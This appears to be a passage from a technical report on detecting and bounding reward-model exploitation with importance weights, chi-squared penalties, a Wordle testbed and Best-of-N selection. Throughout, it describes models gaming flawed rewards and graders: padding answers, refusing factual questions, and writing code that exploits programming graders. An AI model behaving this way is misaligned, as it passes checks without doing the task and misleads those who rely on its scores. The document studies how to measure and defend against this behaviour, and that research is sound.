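The developer can measure the score gain without labels, estimate $\rho$ from the log, and estimate the chi-squared divergence from fresh responses. If the right-hand side is positive, the policy's true value has risen. In the three-answer example, $\rho$ is 0.48, and the theorem guarantees only that the true value has fallen by no more than 0.20, while the actual fall is 0.15.

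The guarantee is hard to obtain. By the same inequality, a policy with a given chi-squared divergence can raise its score by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ standard deviations. An improvement is guaranteed only if the policy achieves more than a fraction $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of that maximum. This fraction is 44% when the correlation $\rho$ is 0.9 and 87% when it is 0.5. The policy in the three-answer example needed 88% of the maximum and reached 63%.

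A language model trained by reinforcement learning has almost no chance of passing the test. Wang and colleagues measured a KL divergence of 112 nats for one policy, which makes $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ at least $10^{24}$, and no policy raises its score by close to that many standard deviations. A policy can also fail the test and still improve the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for every correlation between 0 and 1 there is a case in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, yet no policy passes.

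### Penalising the chi-squared divergence

The theorem also suggests a way to train. Instead of checking the bound afterwards, the developer can maximise it:

$$S(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_S\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

The penalty is stronger when the score is a poorer guide to the true reward. It also weights rare responses very differently than the usual KL penalty does. A response that training has made 1,000 times as likely counts as $\log w \approx 6.9$ in the KL divergence and as $w-1 = 999$ in the chi-squared divergence.

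Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, including an RLHF task in which a large reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. In the other four, actions affect what happens next, so a small change in behaviour at each step can lead to very different situations. The researchers therefore also penalised changes in occupancy, which is how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. For single replies by a language model, the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs.

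| Environment | Starting policy | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Small grid game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
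| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Without a penalty, every policy ended up well below its starting point, which supports the idea that staying close to the old policy limits exploitation. The advantage of chi-squared over KL is less certain. In the RLHF task, the advantage was 0.13, while the results with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27 across runs. The table also shows each method at its best penalty strength, judged by the true reward, which a developer could not observe during training.

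Huang and colleagues apply a chi-squared penalty without training the policy, by rejecting some sampled responses according to their scores. On grade-school maths problems, best-of-$N$ accuracy rose and then fell as $N$ increased, while their method's accuracy did not fall.

A chi-squared penalty also makes later evaluation easier. If the divergence stays below 9, the effective sample size stays above 10% of the number of logged responses, and the doubly robust correction can measure how much exploitation remains. But loss of overlap then stops being a warning sign, because the penalty keeps overlap high whether or not the policy exploits the reward model. Any remaining exploitation must involve responses that the old policy also generated fairly often.

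### Exploitation inside the support

A reward model can be wrong even about familiar kinds of responses. If annotators tend to favour long answers, or if length happened to correlate with quality in the training data, the reward model may overrate long answers even if it was trained on many of them. More data of the same kind would make the model more confident in these scores without correcting them.

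Suppose half of the old policy's answers are short, with a true reward of 0.5, and half are long, with a true reward of 0.45. The reward model scores the short ones correctly but gives the long ones 0.65. A new policy that writes only long answers raises the average score from 0.575 to 0.65, while the true value falls from 0.475 to 0.45. The importance weights are 2 for long answers and 0 for short ones, so the effective sample size is 50% of the actual sample size, which would not look unusual to someone relying on overlap as a warning.

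With 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the doubly robust correction is −0.20 with a standard error of 0.023, so the overrating is obvious. The fall in true value is only 0.025, and detecting it would take about 3,100 logged labels. Good overlap makes exploitation easy to measure but does not make it unlikely.

The behaviours that Wang and colleagues found were partly of this kind, because the starting policies already showed them. One policy, for example, went from leaving 10% of plain factual questions unanswered to leaving 67% unanswered. If that were the only difference between the old and new policies, the effective sample size would be about 22% of the number of logged responses, and a log of the old policy's responses to 10,000 such questions would contain about 1,000 refusals.

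The Qwen policies in the same experiments ended more than 100 nats from their starting points, so reweighting their full responses was impossible. Much of that distance presumably came from changes in wording that had little to do with the exploited behaviour. Two policies can therefore overlap well in the behaviour that matters even when their exact text barely overlaps. A developer who suspects a particular behaviour, such as refusing to answer, can examine the reward model's errors on logged examples of it. This works only if the logged examples resemble the new policy's examples in both type and quality.

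One experiment appears to contradict the argument more directly. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that policies which stayed closer to the reward model's training data exploited the reward model more. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on recorded comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. They repeated this with three values (0.31, 1.00 and 2.38) of the parameter that controls how strongly the method ties the policy to its starting point. They then trained each of the three resulting policies against an ensemble of three small reward models, and measured true reward as accuracy on grade-school maths problems.

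The measure of damage adds up the periods in which the proxy had risen more than accuracy, each relative to its starting level. It rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8 as the tie grew stronger. The average distance between a policy's responses and the reward model's training data fell from 0.175 to 0.163, but disagreement within the ensemble rose from 1.80 to 2.09. This evidence suggests that staying close to familiar data does not protect against exploitation.

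However, the evidence is weak. Three values would be in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs. The gap between relative proxy and relative accuracy was mostly negative, the opposite of what exploitation would produce. In one run it reached −3 million, probably because the measured accuracy at the start was zero and the calculation divided by a number close to zero. The paper proposes that a stronger tie leaves the policy with a narrower range of responses, but its appendix derives the reverse, and the measured range was nearly identical in all three policies. The length example is a better reason to doubt that familiar responses are safe.

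### Losing overlap without exploitation

Overlap can also fall without exploitation, because a policy can move away from the logged answers by improving. Suppose the third answer in the running example is thorough instead of padded, and people would give it 0.9, as the reward model does. The new policy then has a true gain of 0.235 and no exploitation gap, but its weights are unchanged and its effective sample size is still 13%.

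The weights are calculated without the true rewards, so no statistic computed from the weights alone can prove that a policy is exploiting its reward model. Such a statistic can be evidence of exploitation only if exploiting policies usually move differently from improving ones.

How strongly a loss of overlap suggests exploitation also depends on how often harmless policies lose overlap. Suppose 30% of candidate policies exploit their reward model and all of these lose overlap, but so do 80% of the others. A loss of overlap then raises the probability of exploitation only from 30% to 35%. With long responses, reinforcement learning may destroy overlap in nearly every run, and losing it would then be almost no evidence of exploitation.

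### The Wordle experiment

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a direct test of whether weights can identify exploitation. In Wordle, a player has six turns to guess a secret word. After each guess, the game colours each letter's tile green if the letter is in the right place, yellow if it belongs elsewhere in the word, and grey if it is not in the word. The player was a Qwen2.5 language model with half a billion parameters. It chose from a fixed list of 156 words, which made it possible to compute every weight exactly.

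The true reward was higher for games won in fewer turns. The flawed reward gave more points for yellow tiles than for green ones, so a player could increase it by finding the right letters and repeatedly putting them in the wrong places. The flawed reward looked reasonable at first because its correlation with the true reward was 0.67, and the logging policy, which had learned to win the game, scored 1.72 times as much on it as random guessing.

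The author tried seven times to produce an exploiting policy by reinforcement learning and failed each time. Under early versions of the flawed reward, exploitation scored only slightly higher than good play. A later version rewarded the total over all turns, so prolonging a game could score about 3.3, compared with about 2 for a quick win. During that run the policy started prolonging its games, but it had returned to quick wins by the end. Removing the KL penalty did not help either. The author finally wrote a scripted player that pursued yellow tiles, and trained the model to imitate it.

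This produced policies that exploited the flawed reward to different degrees. The most damaged one won only 12.5% of its games. The subtlest took so long to win that its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207, while its score under the flawed reward rose from 0.390 to 0.527. It won 64.5% of its games, compared with 53.0% for the model it started from, so a developer who tracked only the win rate would have counted it as an improvement.

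The logging policy created the log by playing 2,000 games, guessing at random 15% of the time. Every word therefore had a probability of at least about 0.001, which the author calls the exploration floor. For each new policy, the post mainly reports the effective sample size as a share of the log and the share of the new policy's guesses that were at the floor, meaning words that the logging policy would almost never choose except at random. The table also compares each policy's actual flawed score with the self-normalised estimate from the log.

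| Policy | Effective sample size | Guesses at the floor | Flawed score, measured | Flawed score, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different training | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.385–0.401 | 0.397–0.413 |
| Trained on the flawed reward, no exploitation | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.382 | 0.396 |
| Degraded on both rewards | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.355 | 0.365 |
| Genuine improver | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Exploiting, lightly trained | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.443 | 0.321 |
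| Exploiting, wins more games | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.524 | 0.507 |
| Exploiting, most damaged | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| Flawed score up, true score unchanged | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.563 | 0.504 |

All three exploiting policies had an effective sample size of fewer than ten games out of 2,000 (reported as 0.00). But the policy that genuinely improved had only about 60, which is also below the minimum of 100 that the author had set in advance for a reliable estimate. The degraded policy had about 240, so an alarm based on this minimum would have flagged the best policy and missed a bad one.

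The estimates for the first three policies were accurate to within about 0.02. But they are estimates of the flawed score, so their accuracy shows only that the log covers these policies. Detecting exploitation from the log would also require weighting the true scores.

The author first classified the policy in the last row as exploiting because its true score had fallen by 0.051. Two repeat runs of the same training recipe gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, so the author attributed the apparent fall to the winner's curse and withdrew the classification. The policy's flawed score had still risen with no true gain, so the whole increase is an exploitation gap even though the policy did not get worse. Its effective sample size was as low as that of policies that did get worse.

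A more demanding test compared the subtlest exploiting policy with a harmless one that was equally far from the logging policy. The author made the harmless policy's choices more predictable until the variance of its weights was 0.84 times that of the exploiting policy. This harmless policy was actually better than the logging policy, with a true score of 0.347 compared with 0.256. The author then split the log into 20 parts and computed six statistics for both policies on each part:

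- effective sample size
- entropy of the weights (how evenly the total weight is spread over games)
- share of the total weight held by the top 1% of games
- largest weight
- variance of the weights
- self-normalised estimate of the flawed score

The first three statistics separated the two policies perfectly. To count as specific to exploitation, however, a statistic also had to correlate more strongly with the estimated gap between flawed and true score than with the variance of the weights, by a margin the author had fixed in advance. None of the six statistics met this requirement. Effective sample size came closest, with an absolute correlation of 0.44 where the rule required 0.50. Even a pass would have been doubtful evidence, because the estimated gap relied on the same unstable weights as the statistics.

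The perfect separation probably has a simpler cause than exploitation, namely that the log misses much of what the exploiting policy does. Effective sample size depends on the mean of the weights as well as their variance. The exploiting policy had a lower effective sample size even though its weights usually varied less within each part of the log, so its mean weight must have been lower, as happens when a log has poor coverage of the new policy. The unnormalised estimates of the flawed score in the post support this explanation. They fell much further below the real figure for the subtlest exploiting policy (0.194 against 0.524) than for the genuine improver (0.444 against 0.492).

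The share of guesses at the floor was a better sign of exploitation than effective sample size. It was at most 0.05 for the harmless policies, 0.12 for the degraded one and 0.15 to 0.16 for the exploiting ones. The policy that genuinely improved had moved far from the logging policy, but only by choosing more consistently among words that were already fairly likely under the logging policy. For real text, the closest equivalent is the share of fresh responses whose weights exceed the size of the log.

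There are good reasons not to treat this share as a detector. The logging policy makes 15% of its guesses at random and would rarely choose most of those words otherwise, so its own share is probably near 0.15. Yet its effective sample size would be 100%, and it exploits nothing. The policy whose true score did not change had a share of 0.12, the same as the degraded policy. The post also reports only one evaluation seed and has not been peer reviewed.

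The way the author made the exploiting policies may matter even more. All of them learned from scripted players that pursued the same flawed reward and chose words a good player would avoid, so a high share of unusual guesses was almost built in. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a policy already does occasionally, so it may find exploits that look more familiar. For example, in 200 games by the starting model, six-turn games earned about twice as much total flawed reward as two-turn games, so a policy could have raised its reward by prolonging games with ordinary guesses. The author did not test any policy that exploited the reward through familiar guesses, or any good policy with unusual preferences, and acknowledges that either could break the pattern.

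The author suggests only that a developer with many candidate policies could use the share to decide which ones to evaluate directly first. That seems reasonable as long as the developer eventually evaluates the candidates with low shares too.

### Estimating exploits while they are still rare

Weights are more informative about exploitation when the developer can also recognise an exploit. In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used importance sampling to estimate how often a model would exploit flawed automatic graders of programming problems, at a stage when it almost never did. The researchers took samples from a related source that produced exploits more often, and weighted each sample by its probability under the monitored model relative to its probability under that source. The weighted share of exploits estimates the monitored model's exploit rate.

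The monitored model was GPT-OSS-20b, an open model. The researchers trained it on examples of exploits instead of using reinforcement learning, because this took less compute and was more predictable. They also generated about 20,000 responses without steering to measure the real rate of exploits at different points in training.

| Training checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
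|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

Early in training, the estimates were too low by two to five orders of magnitude. They came within a factor of about six of the true rate only when exploits were common enough to find by ordinary sampling. Late in training they exceeded 1, which is impossible for a rate but can happen when the weights are unnormalised.

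The early estimates were too low because the steered samples missed the model's usual way of exploiting the graders. Those samples contained reasoning about exploits from the start, but at checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the model's 56 real exploits contained no such reasoning. They looked like accidents, in which ordinary reasoning led to code that exploited the grader. The steered samples therefore left out most of the relevant probability, as did the log without padded answers. By checkpoint 44, only 16.7% of exploits were of this kind.

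The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. The researchers tried to predict which types of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of responses, and measured success by the AUC, the chance that a type that emerged ranked above one that did not. The AUC was 0.90 after two early checkpoints and 1.00 after three. Samples from an unrelated model gave AUCs of 0.63 and 0.82 respectively, and the probability of example exploits alone did no better than chance.

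The researchers say this was an easy test. It covered only 16 cases, six of which were positive. Most of the negative cases came from models trained on unrelated material, so the method mainly had to distinguish a model trained on exploits from models that were not. Only two negative cases came from the exploit-trained model. A real training run could also produce exploits that nobody had thought to define.

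A rising estimate could still help a developer decide when to pay for labels, but a low estimate doesn't justify skipping them, because the estimates were furthest below the real rate when exploits were arising from the model's ordinary behaviour.

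## Lower confidence bounds on improvement: the case of Best-of-N sampling

Even with good overlap and labels not used in training, an estimate of the new policy's value can exceed the old policy's value by chance. Before deploying the new policy, a developer needs to know how far the true value could plausibly lie from the estimate. Confidence bounds give this range, and they are easiest to use with Best-of-N sampling, where a response's importance weight depends only on how its score ranks and never exceeds $N$.

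### Three possible verdicts

Let $\Delta = V(\pi) - V(\pi_0)$ be the true gain, $\hat\Delta$ its estimate and SE the standard error. With enough effective labels, the estimate's errors are roughly normal, and the one-sided 95% bounds are

$$\text{lower} = \hat\Delta - 1.645\,\text{SE}, \qquad \text{upper} = \hat\Delta + 1.645\,\text{SE}.$$

There are three possible outcomes:

- The lower bound is above zero, so the log shows an improvement.
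- The upper bound is below zero, so the log shows harm.
- Zero lies between the bounds, so the verdict is undetermined.

In the original three-answer example, the true value falls by 0.15. With 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the weighted estimate of the gain has a standard error of 0.038. If the estimate equals the true change, the upper bound is −0.09, and the developer can conclude that the new policy is worse. With 100 labels and the same estimate, the standard error is 0.12 and the upper bound is +0.05, so the verdict is undetermined. This means the developer needs more labels or a reason to keep the old policy, not that the two policies are equally good.

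Unless the true gain is zero, only one of the two firm verdicts can be wrong, so the chance of a wrong verdict is at most 5%. Separate bounds on the exploitation gap $G$ can show that it is positive even when the verdict on the gain is an improvement.

### Bounds that survive very large weights

The normal approximation can fail when a few records carry most of the weight. In *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) looked for a lower bound that holds without this approximation. Their test case was a simulated car that has to drive out of a valley, with 100,000 recorded drives of 20 steps each and rewards scaled to between 0 and 1. The weighted rewards averaged 0.191, but one was about 316, and the largest possible value was about $10^{9.4}$.

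Standard inequalities are of little use here because their margins grow with the largest possible value. One gave a 95% lower bound of −5,831,000 and another gave −129,703. Thomas and his co-authors replaced each weighted reward $X_i$ with $Y_i = \min(X_i, c)$ for a cap $c$. Since the rewards are never negative, capping can only lower the average, and any lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

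$$V(\pi) \;\ge\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n Y_i \;-\; \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)} \;-\; \sqrt{\frac{2\,s_Y^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $s_Y^2$ is the sample variance of the capped values. A low cap lowers the average, and a high one widens the margin, so they chose $c$ on a twentieth of the data and computed the bound on the rest. The result was 0.154.

Capping the weights was dangerous in the doubly robust correction because the important residuals are negative, so capping their weights raises the estimate. Labels between 0 and 1 are never negative, so capping their weights cannot raise the estimate. To get an upper bound on the value, a developer can apply the same formula to $1-\ell$ instead of the label $\ell$ and subtract the result from 1.

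The difference matters in the log of 1,000 responses that contains no padded answers. The doubly robust estimate of the gain is 0.255, with a normal lower bound of about 0.25, which confidently indicates improvement even though the new policy is worse by 0.165. With a cap of 3 fixed in advance, the capped bounds put the new policy's value between about 0.23 and 0.92. This range includes the old policy's value of 0.575, so the capped bounds correctly leave open whether the new policy is better or worse.

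This protection requires a lot of data. In a second test, Thomas and his co-authors used a simulator built from a company's website records, in which the old advertising policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one about 0.086. They needed 2 million visitor records to show an improvement with 95% confidence, and the lower bound was still only 0.077. With 5 million records, it was 0.0803. Jiang and Li note that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, so people use normal approximations instead. Another option is the bootstrap, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the log. According to *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016), earlier work found that bootstrap bounds can reduce the amount of data needed by an order of magnitude. These bounds are also approximate, and if the log contains no padded answers, the resamples won't contain any either.

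### Keeping the old policy when the evidence is weak

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), by the same three authors, uses the lower bound to decide whether to change policies. The algorithm uses a fifth of the data to find one promising candidate and the other four fifths to test it. If the candidate's lower bound reaches a baseline set by the user, usually the old policy's performance, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found" and the old policy stays in place.

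Testing a single candidate avoids the selection bias that comes from searching and testing on the same labels, but repeated tests bring back part of the problem. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* put the chance of at least one wrong approval over $k$ rounds at no more than $2\delta$. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to $k\delta$, so for eight tests at 5% each the chance is at most 40%.

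Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, apply the caution during training instead of afterwards. Their algorithm counts how often each action appears in the log for each situation. Where the count is below a threshold, the algorithm keeps the old policy's probability for that action and optimises only over the remaining actions. In the log without padded answers, the new policy would keep padding at 0.0005 and move all other probability to the good answer, giving a true value of about 0.80.

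The guarantee is that, with high probability, the new policy is worse than the old one by no more than a small tolerance. But the theory requires a very large amount of data. For a five-by-five grid with four possible moves, returns between −1 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and a tolerance of 0.1, it requires about 8 million records of each move in each square at 95% confidence. Laroche and colleagues therefore treat the threshold as a setting to tune. Language models add another difficulty, because almost every long response appears in the log at most once. An algorithm that counted exact responses would copy the old policy nearly everywhere, so it would have to count similar responses together, and an exploiting response may look similar to a good one.

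### The weights of Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws $N$ responses from a reference model, which is the logging policy $\pi_0$ here, and returns the one with the highest score. The importance weight follows from this procedure. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a fresh response from $\pi_0$ scores no higher than $y$, and suppose for now that ties never occur. For Best-of-N to return $y$, one of the $N$ draws must be $y$ and the other $N-1$ must all score lower. There are $N$ positions in which $y$ could appear, so

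$$\pi_N(y|x) = N\,\pi_0(y|x)\,F(y)^{N-1} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_N(y) = N\,F(y)^{N-1}.$$

The response's own probability cancels. A developer who can sample from a model but cannot see its probabilities, as with many commercial models, can still estimate $F$ by checking how many other samples score lower.

The rank of a random response is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The mean squared weight, which determines the effective sample size, is therefore

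$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w_N^2] = \int_0^1 N^2u^{2N-2}\,du = \frac{N^2}{2N-1}.$$

Subtracting 1 gives a chi-squared divergence of $(N-1)^2/(2N-1)$, which *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives as an upper bound. Ties make the actual divergence smaller. The usual formula for the KL divergence also overstates it when there are few distinct responses. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the true KL divergence stops growing as $N$ increases.

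| | $N = 4$ | $N = 256$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the highest-ranked response | 4 | 256 |
| Weight at the 99th percentile | 3.9 | 19.7 |
| Weight of the median response | 0.5 | below $10^{-74}$ |
| Share of responses with a weight above 1 | 37% | 2.2% |
| Mean squared weight | 2.3 | 128 |
| Effective labels in a log of 3,973 | 1,738 | 31 |

For large $N$, a log of $n$ labels is worth about $2n/N$ effective labels, so doubling $N$ halves the evidence.

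The three-answer example shows why the choice of $N$ matters. With only three possible responses, many draws coincide, so the correct weight is $(F^N - F_-^N)/(F - F_-)$, which allows for repeats. Here $F_-$ is the probability of a strictly lower score. For the padded answer at $N=4$, the weight is $(1-0.95^4)/0.05 = 3.71$ instead of 4. The bounds below assume 1,000 yes-or-no labels and an estimate that equals the true gain.

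| $N$ | Average score | True value | Bounds on the gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.560 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.747 | 0.617 | 0.018 to 0.096 | Improvement |
| 8 | 0.816 | 0.581 | −0.032 to 0.074 | Undetermined |
| 16 | 0.855 | 0.463 | −0.160 to −0.033 | Harm |

At first, a larger $N$ mostly replaces plain answers with good ones. Later it mostly replaces good answers with padded ones.

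### How the BoN-DR estimator works

Schweisthal and colleagues developed an estimator, BoN-DR, for a developer who has one labelled response per prompt and can draw more responses from the same model. It is a doubly robust estimate with rank-based weights:

1. **Build a pool.** For each logged prompt, draw $M$ extra responses from the reference model and score them, along with the logged response. None of the extra responses needs a label.
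2. **Estimate the weight.** Count the $L_i$ extra responses that score below the logged one. Without ties, the estimated weight is
$$\hat w_{i,N} = N\binom{L_i}{N-1}\bigg/\binom{M}{N-1}.$$
3. **Compute the plug-in term.** Consider every group of $N$ responses from the $M+1$ available, find the highest-scoring response in each, and average the predicted rewards of these winners. A counting formula does this without listing the groups.
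4. **Add the correction.** Multiply the estimated weight by the label minus the predicted reward of the logged response, and add it to the plug-in term.
5. **Average over prompts,** and repeat steps 2 to 5 for each candidate $N$ using the same pool.

The fraction in the second step is the share of all groups of $N-1$ competitors that the logged response would beat. Each group is a fair draw of competitors, so the estimated weight is right on average for any pool with at least $N-1$ responses. Putting the observed rank $L_i/M$ directly into $N F^{N-1}$ would bias the weight. If a logged response beats five of seven competitors and $N$ is 4, the direct calculation gives a weight of 1.46 and the group calculation gives 1.14.

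A finite pool still adds noise. In a simulation with $N=256$ and an accurate reward predictor, a pool of 256 responses raised the variance by 33.5% compared with knowing the weights exactly, while a pool of 4,096 raised it by only 1.9%. More compute can remove this part of the variance, but not the part caused by having few relevant labels.

To choose $N$, the method subtracts each prompt's estimate at $N=1$ from its estimate at the candidate $N$, then averages the differences to get the estimated gain $\hat\Delta_N$. Because the developer will pick the best of several candidates, the bounds have to hold for all of them at once. The safest simple method divides the 5% error equally among the candidates, as in the union bound that *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (2020) recommends for a finite set of policies. For eight candidates,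 this raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.645 to about 2.50. In the three-answer example, the lower bound on the improvement at $N=4$ would still be positive, at 0.006, after a correction for three candidates, but not after one for eight.

Schweisthal and colleagues use a less wasteful correction. The estimates for neighbouring values of $N$ share prompts and labels, so their errors tend to move together. A bootstrap measures this by giving each prompt's deviation from the average a random normal multiplier and recording the largest standardised error across all candidates. After 2,000 repetitions, the 95th percentile of these maxima becomes the multiplier $c$, and the bounds are

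$$\text{lower}_N = \hat\Delta_N - c\,\frac{\hat\tau_N}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\hat\tau_N$ is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences. The "Safe Improvement" rule picks the $N$ with the highest lower bound if that bound is positive. Otherwise it falls back to $N=1$, which leaves the reference model unchanged.

This rule makes the same choice whether the reward model is doing harm or the result is undetermined. A developer who also wants to detect harm can compute simultaneous upper bounds in the same way. *SNPL* (2025) uses similar joint bounds to require a chosen percentage gain over the baseline, which is useful if a larger $N$ must improve results enough to justify the extra computation.

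### What the no-harm guarantee assumes

The guarantee is that the chosen $N$ has a true value at least as high as the reference model's with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$ minus an error that vanishes as the log grows. The usual choice of $\alpha$ is 5%. It rests on these conditions:

- The logged prompts are independent draws from the distribution that matters, and the logged responses come from the reference model itself.
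- The extra responses are independent draws from the same model and do not depend on the labels.
- The developer fixed the score function and the reward predictor without using the evaluation labels.
- The list of candidates is finite and does not grow with the log, and the pool has at least $N-1$ responses per prompt.
- Labels and predictions have finite variance, and for each candidate $N$ the variance of the per-prompt differences stays above some fixed positive number.

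The reward predictor does not have to be accurate, because the estimated weights are right on average. The guarantee does not cover individual prompts, since the average can rise even if results on some of them get worse.

One of these conditions fails if a provider updates a commercial model after the developer has collected the log. The new samples then no longer come from the model that wrote the logged responses, and the estimated ranks will be wrong. The condition that the error vanishes is a larger concern, because the theory keeps $N$ fixed while the number of labels grows. The developer has only one log, and at $N=256$ even several thousand labels have an effective sample size of only a few dozen.

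### The experiment on maths problems

Schweisthal and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, where a response receives 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The three reference models were Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3.5-4B. Two reward models scored the responses, an older 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project (OASST) and the newer 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2.

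Each problem had 512 stored responses. The researchers used 3,500 problems to fit the reward predictor and 3,973 to estimate values and choose $N$. In each repetition, they revealed the label of one random response per problem and treated the other 511 as the pool. They then measured the chosen $N$ on 1,319 separate test problems, using all the stored responses.

With the OASST reward model, the average score kept rising as $N$ increased, while accuracy peaked and then fell. For Gemma, best-of-256 was 4.23 percentage points more accurate than a single response, though a smaller $N$ was better. For Llama, it was 0.51 points less accurate. For Qwen, accuracy was highest at $N=1$ and best-of-256 lowered it by 1.50 points, so every choice except the fallback reduced accuracy. Skywork was much better at selecting responses, and best-of-256 improved accuracy for all three models.

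At $N=256$, the doubly robust estimates had almost no bias, but their typical errors ranged from 4.0 to 10.2 percentage points, compared with 15.6 to 19.8 points for plain weighted labels. The direct estimate, which is the plug-in term alone, had a bias of 1.3 to 9.7 points but hardly any variance, and its total error was smaller than the doubly robust estimate's in all six combinations. The correction's advantage at this $N$ is that it gives a developer some idea of the uncertainty, whereas the direct estimate's 95% intervals never contained the true value when $N$ was 4 or more.

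An error of several points is also large compared with the effects to be detected. By the sample-size rule for labels between 0 and 1, detecting a loss of 1.5 points could take up to 8,700 effective labels. All 3,973 labels count when $N$ is 1, but the researchers measured an effective sample size of only about 25 for best-of-256 and 10 for best-of-512. The formula predicts 31 and 15.5. Most of the difference comes from the finite pool, since weights estimated from 511 competitors with no ties would leave about 23 and 8 effective labels.

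At $N=512$, a logged response has a nonzero weight only if no other response in its pool scores higher. Without ties, this would happen for about one problem in 512, or 8 of the 3,973 problems. The reported share was 0.5%, or about 20, probably because models sometimes repeated their highest-scoring answer.

The intervals became unreliable in this range. At $N=256$, the doubly robust estimate's 95% intervals contained the true value in only 75% to 90% of repetitions, compared with 92% to 95% for weighted labels. The table shows the effect on the choice of $N$. Each entry is the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 100 repetitions. Brackets give the share of repetitions in which the chosen $N$ was worse than a single response, and are omitted when that share was zero.

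| Reward model and reference model | Always 256 | Highest doubly robust estimate | Doubly robust lower bound | Weighted-label lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma | 4.23 | 4.51 | 3.98 | 3.25 |
| OASST, Llama | −0.51 (100%) | −0.09 (53%) | −0.05 (12%) | 0.01 |
| OASST, Qwen | −1.50 (100%) | −0.82 (73%) | −0.19 (14%) | 0.00 (1%) |
| Skywork, Gemma | 23.71 | 22.91 | 20.57 | 16.17 |
| Skywork, Llama | 15.92 | 15.07 | 14.12 | 8.86 |
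| Skywork, Qwen | 3.11 | 2.91 | 2.23 | 0.38 |

Using the lower bound instead of the highest estimate reduced harmful choices for Qwen with OASST from 73% to 14%, still well above the nominal 5%, and lowered the median chosen $N$ from 64 to 1. The average loss of 0.19 points came entirely from the 14 harmful repetitions, which lost about 1.4 points each on average, nearly as much as always using $N=256$. The rule therefore seems to have chosen a very large $N$ when it failed. Adding $N=512$ to the candidates raised the rate of harmful choices from 14% to 33% for Qwen and from 12% to 24% for Llama.

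The weighted-label rule did almost no harm, although its estimates were far noisier. This is probably because the two estimates err in opposite directions when the log misses important responses. Weighted labels are never negative, so missing a heavily weighted response makes both the estimate and its standard error too small, and the lower bound tends to stay low. The large terms in the doubly robust correction are negative, because they come from wrong answers that the predictor expected to be right. If the log happens to contain none of these with a high weight, the estimate is too high and its standard error is too small, so the lower bound can be positive for a harmful $N$. The same problem occurred in a more severe form in the log without padded answers.

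The direct estimate chose $N$ better than its intervals would suggest. It caused no harm in five of the six combinations. In the sixth, Qwen with OASST, it chose a harmful $N$ every time, usually 4, but lost only 0.28 points. However, its predictor was trained on thousands of labelled problems of the same kind. In a simulation where the predictor greatly overrated rare, bad responses, the direct estimate chose $N=256$ and lost 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the doubly robust lower bound gained 0.067 out of a possible 0.071. A developer cannot tell from the predictions alone which of these situations applies.

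It is sensible to limit the candidate values of $N$ before looking at any estimates. By the $2n/N$ rule, keeping at least 100 effective labels in a log of 3,973 limits $N$ to about 79, or 64 on a grid of powers of two. The minimum of 100 is a judgement and does not restore the guarantee, but it removes the candidates whose intervals were least reliable.

### What does not carry over to reinforcement learning

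Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so the importance weights no longer follow from a known selection procedure. In theory, the policy that exactly maximises the KL-penalised score has weights that depend only on the score and the prompt. Real training stops before reaching that policy and also changes wording, length and format in ways the score does not determine, so two responses with the same score can have very different weights. A developer has to calculate each weight from the response's probabilities under the original and trained models. A model that only returns text does not provide these probabilities.

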